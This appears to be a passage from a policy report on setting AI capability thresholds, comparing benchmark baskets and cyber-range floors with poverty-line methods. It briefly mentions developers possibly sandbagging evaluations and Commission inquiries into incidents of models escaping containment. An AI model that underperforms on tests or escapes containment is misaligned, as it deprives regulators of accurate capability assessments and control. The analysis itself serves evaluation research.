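### From four scores to one

As an example, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on the first four tests. They set the weights by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to reduce many columns of numbers to a few that summarize them.

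The analyst first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting the test's average from each score and dividing by the test's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If a test has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 75 becomes 1.5. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that spreads the models out most, which is called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise the analyst could increase the spread just by making all the weights larger. The second component is the weighted sum that spreads the models out most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

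If two tests have a positive correlation r, they get the same weight and the first component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance. That share is 90 percent when the correlation is 0.8 and 50 percent when the tests are unrelated, which is no better than using either test alone.

For four unrelated tests, each component would account for 25 percent. Hobbhahn and colleagues found 69 percent for the first component, 18 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. If every pair of tests were equally correlated, 69 percent would imply a correlation of about 0.59. So models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, with plenty of exceptions. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as "general capabilities" and use it as the score:

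score = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

G is the result on GPQA-diamond, P on MMLU-Pro, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. Each result is written as a fraction, so 73.5 percent is 0.735. Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model a score of zero.

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores varied least on that test, so a one-point lead there counts for more. On the common scale, the four tests have nearly equal weights, between 23 and 26 percent each. The weights depend entirely on how scores vary across models and don't measure harm. PCA would give a test of bomb-making a low weight if its scores correlated poorly with those on the other tests.

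Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which the tests get equal weights or the regulator sets the weights by judgement. They expect it to lose very little, and in their data a plain average of the four results ranks the top 20 models in the same order as the formula.

### The reference model

The formula ranks models, but a regulator still has to decide where to draw the line. Hobbhahn and colleagues would have the regulator pick a model that it considers borderline and use that model's score as the threshold. For illustration they picked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and they call the choice arbitrary. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, came just below it:

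| | Multiplier | GPT-4o result | GPT-4o points | Mistral Large result | Mistral Large points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 | 0.697 | 1.81 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 | 0.419 | 1.37 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 | 0.556 | 1.28 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 | 0.866 | 1.71 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Score | | | 0.98 | | 0.93 |

With unrounded multipliers, the study gets 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Mistral Large. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, were on or above the line.

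Mistral Large missed the cut-off by 0.051. Each 100 percentage points on GPQA-diamond add 3.27 to the score, so the model needed about 1.6 percentage points more on that test (0.051/3.27 = 0.016). GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so three or four more right answers would have put Mistral Large in the class with extra legal duties. A different set of 198 equally hard questions could easily have made that difference, because the standard error at this level is about 3.5 percentage points.

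These scores are out of date. The newest model in the table dates from January 2025, and some of the entries were wrong even then. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. The smallest Llama 2 model is listed at 73.3 percent on MATH-level-5, just ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview, which is hard to believe. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a mock example with many known failures. The multipliers and variance shares come from the same table, so they are also only illustrations.

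### Does the line survive the loss of a test?

A basket is supposed to keep working when one of its tests fails. To check this, Hobbhahn and colleagues altered their data in several ways and compared the model rankings before and after. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. A tau of 1 means the ranking did not change, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

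| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points on every result | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.82 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

(For 10 points of noise, the study prints both 0.72 and 0.82. Only 0.82 corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs.)

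The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 pairs changed order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but they call their analysis preliminary.

That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but most of those pairs, such as o1-preview and Llama 2, are too far apart to matter to a regulator. The result is fragile close to the line. GPT-4o beat Mistral Large on three tests and lost clearly on MATH-level-5. If the other multipliers stay the same, removing any test except MATH-level-5 puts Mistral Large ahead. Even the smallest amount of noise in the table typically moves a model's score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap, and would lift Mistral Large over a fixed line about one time in three.

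So losing a test from the basket is a problem mainly for models near the line. A regulator could treat scores within some margin of the line as undecided and examine those models more closely.

### Testing in stages

Running every test on every model would be wasteful, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three steps. The first clears any model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro. The second tests the rest on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent. Only the models that remain after both steps take the other tests and get an overall score.

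The first step would have cleared 19 of the 33 models. The second would have cleared three more, assuming a model is cleared if it fails either test (the study's wording is ambiguous). Nine of the remaining 11 were on or above the line. These two steps would have saved a lot of work without clearing any model that the formula would have put on or above the line.

One of the 19 was DeepSeek-R1, whose faulty score of 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro would have ended its evaluation before anyone tested its other abilities. A quick first test is only safe if somebody checks that the model was performing at its best and had enough room to answer.

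To prevent such differences, Hobbhahn and colleagues would have the regulator prescribe how to run each test. On the question-and-answer tests, for example, models would reason step by step without seeing worked examples, and testers would average three runs on most of them. For the agent tests, models would get basic tools for running commands and editing code. They argue that the best possible tools are unnecessary because the aim is only to compare models. This makes sense for finding the most advanced models, but a danger threshold requires stronger elicitation, since a serious attacker will use the best tools available.

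Companies might also score low on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator got a much better result using the company's stated methods, the regulator's result would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect companies to avoid low scores because they make a model look weak to customers. That argument is decent for mathematics and coding, which companies advertise, but much weaker for weapons knowledge, where a low score does a company little harm and may even be good publicity.

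### How the anchor compares with Tendulkar's

Both methods start from a case and use it to set the threshold. The Tendulkar group accepted that 25.7 percent of urban Indians were poor and found the spending level that gave this result. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that GPT-4o is borderline and use its score as the threshold. This is useful because people who disagree about definitions may still agree about a case.

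The Tendulkar group had an official figure that few people disputed. An AI regulator would have to choose a model and defend the choice, and every company just above the line would have a reason to object. But anyone with access to a reference model can test it again, whereas the household interviews of 2004–05 can't be repeated.

The more important difference is how the line is updated. The Tendulkar group used its anchor once and then adjusted the line for prices, so that it kept representing the same standard of living. Hobbhahn and colleagues would review the benchmarks, threshold and testing instructions every six months, and would raise the threshold as the best models improved. They have little choice, because the law's phrase "the most advanced" sets a relative standard, like a poverty line set at 60 percent of median income.

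Their own example shows how fast such a line can move. They used GPT-4o as the reference for February 2025, but thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July. Neither is in the table, but o1-preview is, with a score of 2.79. If it were the reference, the number of models on or above the line would fall from nine to two, and the other seven would leave the class even though their abilities hadn't changed.

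A danger line should not rise every six months. A regulator could instead choose a reference model that experts consider borderline dangerous and keep the threshold at that model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that the method works with any reference model. But a general score would still have to track the danger in question.

A relative line can still help decide which models to test. Another study in the same collection, the Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks* (2025), recommends expensive safety tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses. A line that rises with the frontier is risky even for this purpose, because older models eventually fall below it and are no longer sent for testing, whether or not anyone has found them safe.

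### Does a basket measure more than one thing?

How well a general basket predicts dangerous skills depends on whether benchmark scores reflect one underlying ability or many.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied PCA to the data behind Epoch AI's own index of 39 benchmarks, leaving out benchmarks from before 2023 and models with fewer than eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, with positive and fairly similar weights on all the main tests. That is more impressive than 69 percent of the variance across four tests, because the first component would account for far less among a few dozen unrelated tests than among four. But many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled them in from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

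Epoch AI compared the remaining components with those from random data of the same shape. Only the second was larger than chance would suggest, and only slightly. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The bottom five were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

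Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. The heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, although developers could be buying such data even if its benefits spread widely.

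Hacking and virology skills should rise with the general score in a deep world. In a contingent world, they do so only while developers happen to improve everything together, so a general basket could miss a model trained mainly for hacking.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have seen in training, and checking whether the results follow the general score. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the models saw in training.

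The ADeLe Team (2026), in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, objects to the whole approach. Psychologists use similar statistics to study human intelligence, but the structure of people's abilities changes little over time, and researchers spent decades developing varied tests. AI models change every few months, and the available benchmarks are narrow. One earlier study of language models found three underlying factors, another found one, and Epoch AI, using mostly reasoning and mathematics tests, found two. The ADeLe Team blames these disagreements on the changing models and the limited tests.

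Its most important point for a danger threshold is that PCA can only find abilities on which models differ. If every model in the sample has an ability, or every model lacks it, the ability explains none of the variance and the analysis misses it. Suppose all 33 models fail a test of guiding someone through laboratory work with a virus. The test then adds nothing to the first component, and the formula will give this skill no weight when a thirty-fourth model acquires it. A regulator who cares about new dangers would want that test in the basket anyway.

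ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", starts from the tasks instead. The team, which published the method in *Nature* in 2026, defined 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. Annotators rate the level of each ability that a task requires, following detailed descriptions of the levels. The team then measures how often a model succeeds at each level. If a model usually fails tasks above level 3 in reasoning, it will probably fail a new task that requires level 4 reasoning, however much it knows about the subject.

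The method predicts individual successes and failures fairly well. Across 15 models, its predictions on unfamiliar kinds of task scored between 0.73 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers intended. MMLU-Pro and MATH each scored 17 percent, meaning that of the six abilities each benchmark either claimed to measure or actually measured, only one was both claimed and measured.

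The ADeLe Team is promoting its own method, and it admits that the first version dates from early 2025 and needs updating for much stronger models and agents. The 18 abilities were also chosen by human judgement, though the team reports that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers check the method's predictions against real results. The main advantage for a danger threshold is that the levels describe tasks, so they don't shift when a new model comes out, and an absolute line is possible in principle. Someone would still have to decide which combinations of ability levels are dangerous, and a method that predicts performance on exam questions well may not do so for a months-long attack.

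The Joint Research Centre's collection contains both approaches. Hobbhahn and colleagues use PCA, while *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* uses ADeLe to measure four broad areas of thinking and combines them into one measure of generality, to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all.

### What the Commission has done since

*Article 51* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when necessary to keep up with technology. As far as public documents show, the Commission has not adopted the basket or anything like it. According to its *General FAQ*, a model can enter the systemic-risk class either by passing the compute threshold or through an individual Commission decision that its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. The FAQ mentions no benchmark or cut-off score.

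A company whose model exceeds the compute threshold can still argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. A standard basket of benchmarks would help, even without legal force, because each company can currently choose the evidence that suits it.

The Commission seems to have given capability criteria a low priority. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note from February, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that dozens of models would soon pass the compute threshold. It also reported that experts and EU governments had urged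 the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts, whose tasks include advising on how to classify and evaluate models. On November 23 the panel was still discussing the scope of its first work on evaluations, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The panel had also contributed questions to the Commission's inquiries about incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped containment.

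Three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have called on the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' compute use and evaluation results. In an open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about their own models.

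## How should the items in a capability basket be combined?

The rule for combining abilities should depend on how they lead to harm. If an attack fails unless every step works, evaluators should multiply the steps' chances of success. If a step can be done in two ways, they should calculate the chance that at least one works. A plain average is simpler but usually wrong for a danger threshold, because it lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for a household budget, since money saved on one thing can buy another, but a model can't trade one ability for another.

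### Why a household's basket adds up

The Tendulkar group could add up rice, school fees and medicine because a family pays for all of them with the same money. If y lists the quantities a family has, z the quantities in a target basket and p the prices, the family is poor when p·y is less than p·z. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, call this approach "unidimensional", because it reduces everything to one sum before anyone decides who is poor.

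Prices make good weights because they are the rates at which families can swap one good for another. If a kilogram of rice costs as much as two notebooks, a family can give up the rice and buy the notebooks instead. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, argues that prices are defensible weights when markets are complete, competitive and free of distortions. Real markets fall short of this, but economists have a theory to guide their corrections, for instance where rationing distorts a price.

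AI evaluators have neither the prices nor the theory, since nobody buys or sells percentage points on a test. The principal-component weights that Hobbhahn and colleagues use can't replace them, because those weights reflect only how scores vary. *Endogenous Weights and Multidimensional Poverty* (Dutta, Nogales and Yalonetzky, 2021) also shows that many weights computed from the data violate key properties of a poverty index.

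### When every step has to work

Suppose an attack has five steps, and testers measure how often two models complete each step. Model A succeeds 90 percent of the time on four steps and 20 percent of the time on the fifth. Model B succeeds 76 percent of the time on all five. Both models average 76 percent, since (4 × 0.9 + 0.2)/5 = 0.76.

If the attack fails whenever a step fails, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing it is the product of the five chances:

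A: 0.9⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

B: 0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25

B is almost twice as likely to succeed. Even if A's high scores on the first four steps were perfect, it would complete only 20 percent of attacks.

The tie between the averages also depends on how the steps are scored. If testers give credit only when a model completes a step twice in a row, 0.9 becomes 0.81, 0.2 becomes 0.04 and 0.76 becomes 0.58, so A's average is 0.66 and B's is 0.58. If they give credit for at least one success in two tries, A's average is 0.86 and B's is 0.94. A regulator who used averages could therefore make either model look more capable by changing the rule for giving credit.

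Multiplication also has a problem, because it assumes the steps are independent. The product is exactly right only if each number is the chance of completing a step *given that all the earlier steps worked*, and separate tests don't measure that. Suppose 76 percent of company networks are badly defended, and B completes every step on those networks and none on the others. It scores 0.76 on each step, but its chance of completing the whole attack is 0.76, not the 0.25 that multiplication gives. If its failures fell on different networks at different steps, the chance could be as low as zero. From the separate scores alone, an evaluator can conclude only that B's chance is between 0 and 0.76, and A's between 0 and 0.2.

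Errors of this size may well occur in practice. Anterola and colleagues estimated in two ways how often an AI-assisted attacker would take over a corporate network. Multiplying borrowed estimates for each phase gave 0.084. Counting how often Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack gave 0.60, about seven times as much. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the phase estimates were for ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Still, the gap is a good reason to test the whole chain where possible.

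A regulator also shouldn't use the same list of factors for every danger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against using one universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access. People can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, and multiplying by autonomy would wrongly put that risk near zero.

### When there is another way through

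Attackers can often get around a step that a model does badly. Suppose they have a second, independent way to complete the fifth step, such as hiring a specialist, and it works 60 percent of the time. The step now fails only if both routes fail. For model A, the probability of that is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the probability of completing the step rises from 0.2 to 0.68. The probability of completing the whole attack rises from 0.13 to 0.9⁴ × 0.68, or about 0.45.

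People using model B can hire the same specialist, but they gain much less. B's fifth step improves from 0.76 to 0.90, which raises its product from 0.25 to 0.30. A looked safer than B when used alone, but is clearly more dangerous when the specialist is included.

The general formula for a step with several independent routes is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Anterola and colleagues use it for the start of a cyberattack, where an attacker can either trick an employee or exploit a flaw in the software. Assuming such a step has only one route makes an attack look harder than it is.

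A model's weakness at one step is therefore little reassurance unless evaluators have looked for substitutes, including human help, ordinary software and other AI models. They would have to repeat the search as these improve. Model A could become much more dangerous without changing at all if someone else released a tool that handles the fifth step.

The formula can also cover a whole basket if any one of the abilities would be enough to cause harm. For the five scores in the example, it gives 0.9999 for model A and 0.9992 for model B, which barely separates them. With a long enough list of abilities, almost every model would look dangerous.

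### Counting abilities over a line

Economists who measure health and schooling alongside income also lack prices for some of what they measure. Alkire and Foster avoid the need for prices by counting deprivations, using two cut-offs. The first applies within each dimension, so a person might count as deprived in schooling if they never finished high school. The second, k, is the minimum number of deprivations that makes someone poor.

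Who counts as poor depends heavily on k. Setting k at 1, the "union" approach, counts anyone with at least one deprivation as poor. With many dimensions, this covers most of the population, including people few would call poor. *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index* (Alkire, 2010) gives the example of a self-made millionaire who never went to school. Setting k at the total number of dimensions, the "intersection" approach, counts only people deprived in every dimension as poor, so it excludes a healthy person who lacks everything else.

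A capability basket would count the abilities a model has instead of the things a person lacks. AI companies already use something like the union approach across different risks. A model that reaches the threshold for either biological weapons or cyberattacks needs stronger safeguards, which makes sense because each is dangerous by itself. For the steps of a single attack, the intersection approach, which counts a model only if it can do all of them, fits better.

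Counting passed steps can reverse the order of the two example models, depending on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 for each step, A passes four steps and B passes five. With a cut-off of 0.8, A still passes four and B passes none.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Every step must succeed | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Every step, with a second route for the fifth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
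| Steps passed at a cut-off of 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Steps passed at a cut-off of 0.8 | 4 | 0 |

A rule that restricted models scoring at least 0.5 on all five steps would cover only B, and one that required at least 0.8 on four steps would cover only A. A cut-off of 0.75 would be worse than either. If each test had 50 tasks, B's score would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so B would have a roughly even chance of passing each step.

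Alkire and Foster accept that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and recommend recalculating the results with nearby ones. They varied k using data on the income, health, health insurance and schooling of about 46,000 American adults surveyed in 2004. Their poverty index was highest for Hispanic adults and lowest for white adults at every k from one to four deprivations. The comparison between A and B reverses under the same kind of test. A regulator who saw such a reversal should distrust the count and look at how the attack works.

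Counting has one advantage over averaging, which is that it requires only that each test put models in the right order. A change in the scoring therefore doesn't matter if the cut-off changes with it. If testers require two successes in a row instead of one, a cut-off of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and A still passes four steps and B five. But counting also loses information, because at a cut-off of 0.8 a score of 0.79 counts the same as 0.01.

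Weights can reflect that some abilities matter more than others. Alkire and Foster describe a scheme that gives half the total weight to one dimension and divides the rest equally. In the example, the fifth step would get a weight of 2.5 and the other four 0.625 each. If k is 2.5, a model is over the line when it passes either the fifth step or all the others. If k is slightly higher, it has to pass the fifth step and at least one other. At a cut-off of 0.5 per step, A is over the first line but not the second, while B is over both.

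Weights can be misleading, though. Suppose three abilities have weights of 3, 2 and 2, and the cut-off k is 4. Any two reach the cut-off and no single one does, so all three matter equally despite their different weights. For this reason, *Counting-based multidimensional poverty identification* argues that the smallest combinations of deprivations that make someone poor describe a rule better than its weights do. A regulator could likewise publish the smallest combinations of abilities that would put a model over the threshold.

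Listing combinations would also help with interactions between dimensions, which simple counting can't handle, as Permanyer and Riffe point out in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*. Suppose abilities 1 and 2 together make an attack possible, as do 3 and 4, but 1 and 3 are harmless together, as are 2 and 4. No set of weights can classify all four pairs correctly. The weights in each dangerous pair must add up to at least k, so all four weights must add up to at least 2k. But the weights in each harmless pair must add up to less than k, so the same four weights must add up to less than 2k.

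### India's national index

India turned to this kind of counting after the Tendulkar line fell out of use. NITI Aayog, the government think tank that replaced the Planning Commission, publishes a national index based on Alkire and Foster's method. According to *Multidimensional Poverty in India since 2005-06* (2024), the index has 12 indicators, compared with 10 in the global version. *Assumptions Matter*, by Krishnan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), identifies the two additions as bank accounts and maternal health.

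The indicators fall under health, education and standard of living, and each heading carries a third of the weight. A person's score is the total weight of their deprivations. The Wire reports that a person counts as poor only if the score is above 0.33. Someone deprived in everything under one heading and nothing else would score one third and just qualify. Many people with a mixture of smaller problems would also qualify.

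Firstpost's *Over 20 crore Indians living in ‘multidimensional poverty’* reports that 24.85 percent of Indians were multidimensionally poor in 2015–16 and 14.96 percent in 2019–21, a fall of about 135 million people. For 2022–23, officials had no new survey, so they extended the earlier trend.

Krishnan and colleagues object that the indicators, the weights and the cut-off depend on subjective judgement. Tendulkar's line also depended on judgement, especially in the choice of anchor. But once the group had chosen the anchor, prices and household spending determined much of the rest, whereas somebody has to choose every weight in an index like NITI Aayog's.

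The method is widely used nonetheless. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 108 countries and counts 1.2 billion people as poor, or 18.9 percent of those countries' population. *238 million Indians are multidimensionally poor* (Mahapatra, 2026) reports the Indian part of that total.

### The dispute over weights

When the global index first appeared in 2010, Ravallion (2010), in *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index*, complained that it added up "apples and oranges" even though their relative price was unknown. The index gave a third of the weight to health, divided between two indicators, and a third to living standards, divided between six. The death of a child therefore had a weight of 1/6, and each living-standard indicator had 1/18. Ravallion asked how a child's death could be equivalent to having a dirt floor, cooking with wood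 and owning no radio, television, telephone, bike or car, three deprivations that together also had a weight of 1/6.

He had found something similar in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income with life expectancy. Its formula implicitly valued an extra year of life very little in poor countries and at four to five times annual income per person in rich ones. He suspected users would have objected if they had noticed.

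Alkire, who helped create the global index, replied that its weights were public and that anyone could recalculate it with different weights. Sickness, death and illiteracy may have no prices, but leaving them out gives them a weight of zero, which is little better. Policymakers make these trade-offs anyway, so it helps to state them openly. She also argued that the exact weights may not matter if the conclusions hold across a range of them.

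Publishing a weight makes it easier to challenge but doesn't show that it is right. The test across a range of weights is more useful, and the ranking of the two example models fails it. If the fifth step gets a weight of w and the other four share the rest equally, A's weighted average is 0.9 − 0.7w, while B's is always 0.76. A is ahead if w is below 0.2, B is ahead if it is above, and the two tie at 0.2, which is where all five steps have equal weight.

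Within a single attack, evaluators can avoid the dispute over weights by multiplying the scores for its steps, because the way the attack works determines how much each step matters. Ravallion's objection remains serious for a basket that mixes different dangers, since there is no natural way to decide how much hacking skill equals a given level of skill in virology.

He preferred to keep the indicators separate, like the dials on a dashboard. An analyst could then use the best data for each, whereas all the data for the global index have to come from one household survey. AI evaluators don't face that restriction, because they can run every test on the same model.

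A dashboard of averages has a different drawback. Alkire pointed out that if 30 percent of people are malnourished and 30 percent of children are out of school, separate figures can't show whether the same families have both problems. Alkire, Foster and Santos continued the argument with Ravallion in *Where Did Identification Go?* (2011). Similarly, an industry-wide chart of the best AI score on each test would not show whether one model has all the abilities an attack needs or several models have one each.

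### Expected harm as a substitute for prices

Evaluators could also put abilities in a common unit by estimating how much harm each one adds. Anterola and colleagues do this with an expected-harm formula (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) and add up the results for different kinds of attack.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with each example model, and each success does $1 million of damage. If every step has to work, the expected harm is about $131 million a year with A and $254 million with B. Improving A's weak step from 0.2 to 0.3 would add $66 million, while improving one of its strong steps from 0.9 to 1 would add $15 million.

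These amounts are partly like prices, because they express any ability in dollars. But unlike the price of rice in a shop, which is the same for every customer, the value of an ability depends on what else the model can do, so a fixed table of weights could not reproduce it. For B, ten more percentage points on any single step would add $33 million.

The method also works only for harms that share a unit. Anterola and colleagues measure cyberattacks in dollars and biological attacks in casualties, and they avoid converting between them because any value for a life is open to dispute. A regulator who wants a single total for all risks therefore still faces Ravallion's problem.

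A bigger practical difficulty is the quality of the estimates. Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and estimate how much harm an AI model would add to each if anyone could use it:

| Ability | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | $55.9 billion |
| Claude Mythos Preview | $67.9 billion |

The estimates depend surprisingly little on the ability in question. Even a model that never completes the simulated attack has an estimate nearly fifty times the $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference. All three models exceed that reference by so much that the dollar figures would be useless for deciding which of them needs stronger safeguards.

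This is because almost three-quarters of the highest figure comes from phishing, simple malware and other high-volume crime. That share is an assumption. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack to add up to the $500 billion they assumed cybercrime costs globally. That total is very uncertain, and every figure in the table would change in proportion to it.

They also leave out any help that AI gives to defenders. If defenders could prevent 75 percent of the added high-volume crime, the figure for Mythos would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. That is still far above $1 billion, so the conclusion that unrestricted public access is risky still holds if the rest of the model is roughly right.

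The estimates for restricted access are much weaker. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. Anterola and colleagues estimate that limiting access to vetted customers would achieve this, but they acknowledge that their figures for how well vetting works are unsourced guesses. They treat the 1.5 percent as a target for auditors to check.

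### A floor based on completed attacks

For the threshold itself, Anterola and colleagues set the dollars aside and use a cyber range, a simulated corporate network where a model has to complete an attack of 32 steps. The results run up to April 2026:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a smaller budget) | 0 of 10 |
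| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Like A and B, the last two models have the same average but quite different completion rates. The gap in completion rates may be partly luck. If two equally good models completed eight of the 20 attempts between them, the split would be at least as uneven as six and two about one time in six.

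Under the proposed minimum, or "floor", a model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of full completions was distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the tools and number of attempts in advance and allow 100 million tokens per attempt. Fixing the token budget matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

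This is an all-steps rule, but evaluators only check whether the model completes the attack, so they don't have to multiply anything, choose weights or assume that the steps are independent. A rule based on zero is also easier to defend than one based on 5 percent. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack even once, and the floor would have caught both GPT-5.5 and Mythos.

Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one noisy result couldn't decide the matter. In practice this adds nothing, because a single completion is enough to meet the requirement. One success in ten attempts puts the lower end of a 95 percent interval at about 0.25 percent, and a model that can't complete the attack will never succeed.

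The number of attempts therefore matters more than the proposal suggests. A model that completes the attack 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of crossing the floor in ten attempts, but would very probably cross it in fifty. A regulator would have to choose the number of attempts as carefully as any other cut-off.

The range also has only one starting point, so it doesn't test whether a model could find another way in. A model that failed on this range might succeed against a different network, or with help on the step it couldn't complete.

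Anterola and colleagues also propose higher floors for finding unknown software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets. Teams of AI agents had already found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which Anterola and colleagues consider enough to pass the flaw-finding floor for that kind of software. OpenAI's Astra, which took over a hardened operating system in tests, would very likely pass the lowest floor easily, so the higher ones now matter more.

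They could not set a floor for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks are too rare to provide data and no unsaturated, independently validated test covers the whole process. Their threshold for automated AI research uses the speed of progress instead.

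## How would a capability basket be built for one risk and kept current?

A regulator could build a capability basket by following the Tendulkar group's steps. It would choose an anchor, list the tasks, fix the test conditions, combine the results, check them against outside evidence and decide how to update the line. AI that automates AI research is a good example because the leading developers have published thresholds for it and there is new evidence on how close one developer is to its threshold. Fixing the test conditions needs special care because a score means little without a stated computing budget. Updating the line also needs care because a new test can move it by accident.

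### Choosing the anchor

The Tendulkar group started from a figure people already accepted. For automated research, the nearest equivalent is the common threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, which a model meets if it makes AI progress run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They based it on the wording of developers' frameworks. OpenAI's describes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's describes two years of normal progress in one year. Google DeepMind's mentions only a substantial acceleration.

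OpenAI's and Anthropic's versions imply the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three. If r is normal progress per year, a year at double speed adds 2r − r = r. At five times normal speed, m months add (5r − r) × m/12 = rm/3, which equals r when m is 3.

The two rules can still lead to opposite conclusions. A company that worked at twice the normal speed for ten years would cross Anthropic's line in the first year but never cross the common line. Anterola and colleagues made the common line lenient because they intend it as a floor that every company should be willing to accept.

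Both anchors are outcomes, which avoids having to guess what test score matters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a forecast that required such a guess in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had been forecasting automated coding from the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Nobody knew which time horizon would mean that coding was automated, or whether any finite one would.

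To measure the rate of progress, Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks. They take a company's newest leading model and go back to the most recent one that is at least three months older:

rate = (new score − old score) / time between the releases

The company's recent rate of gain is then divided by its normal rate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 on Anthropic's version of the index, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 about 134 days later, in April 2026, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's models had gained 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the ratio is 2.66, well below the threshold of five. Crossing that threshold would have required a gain of about 20 points in three months.

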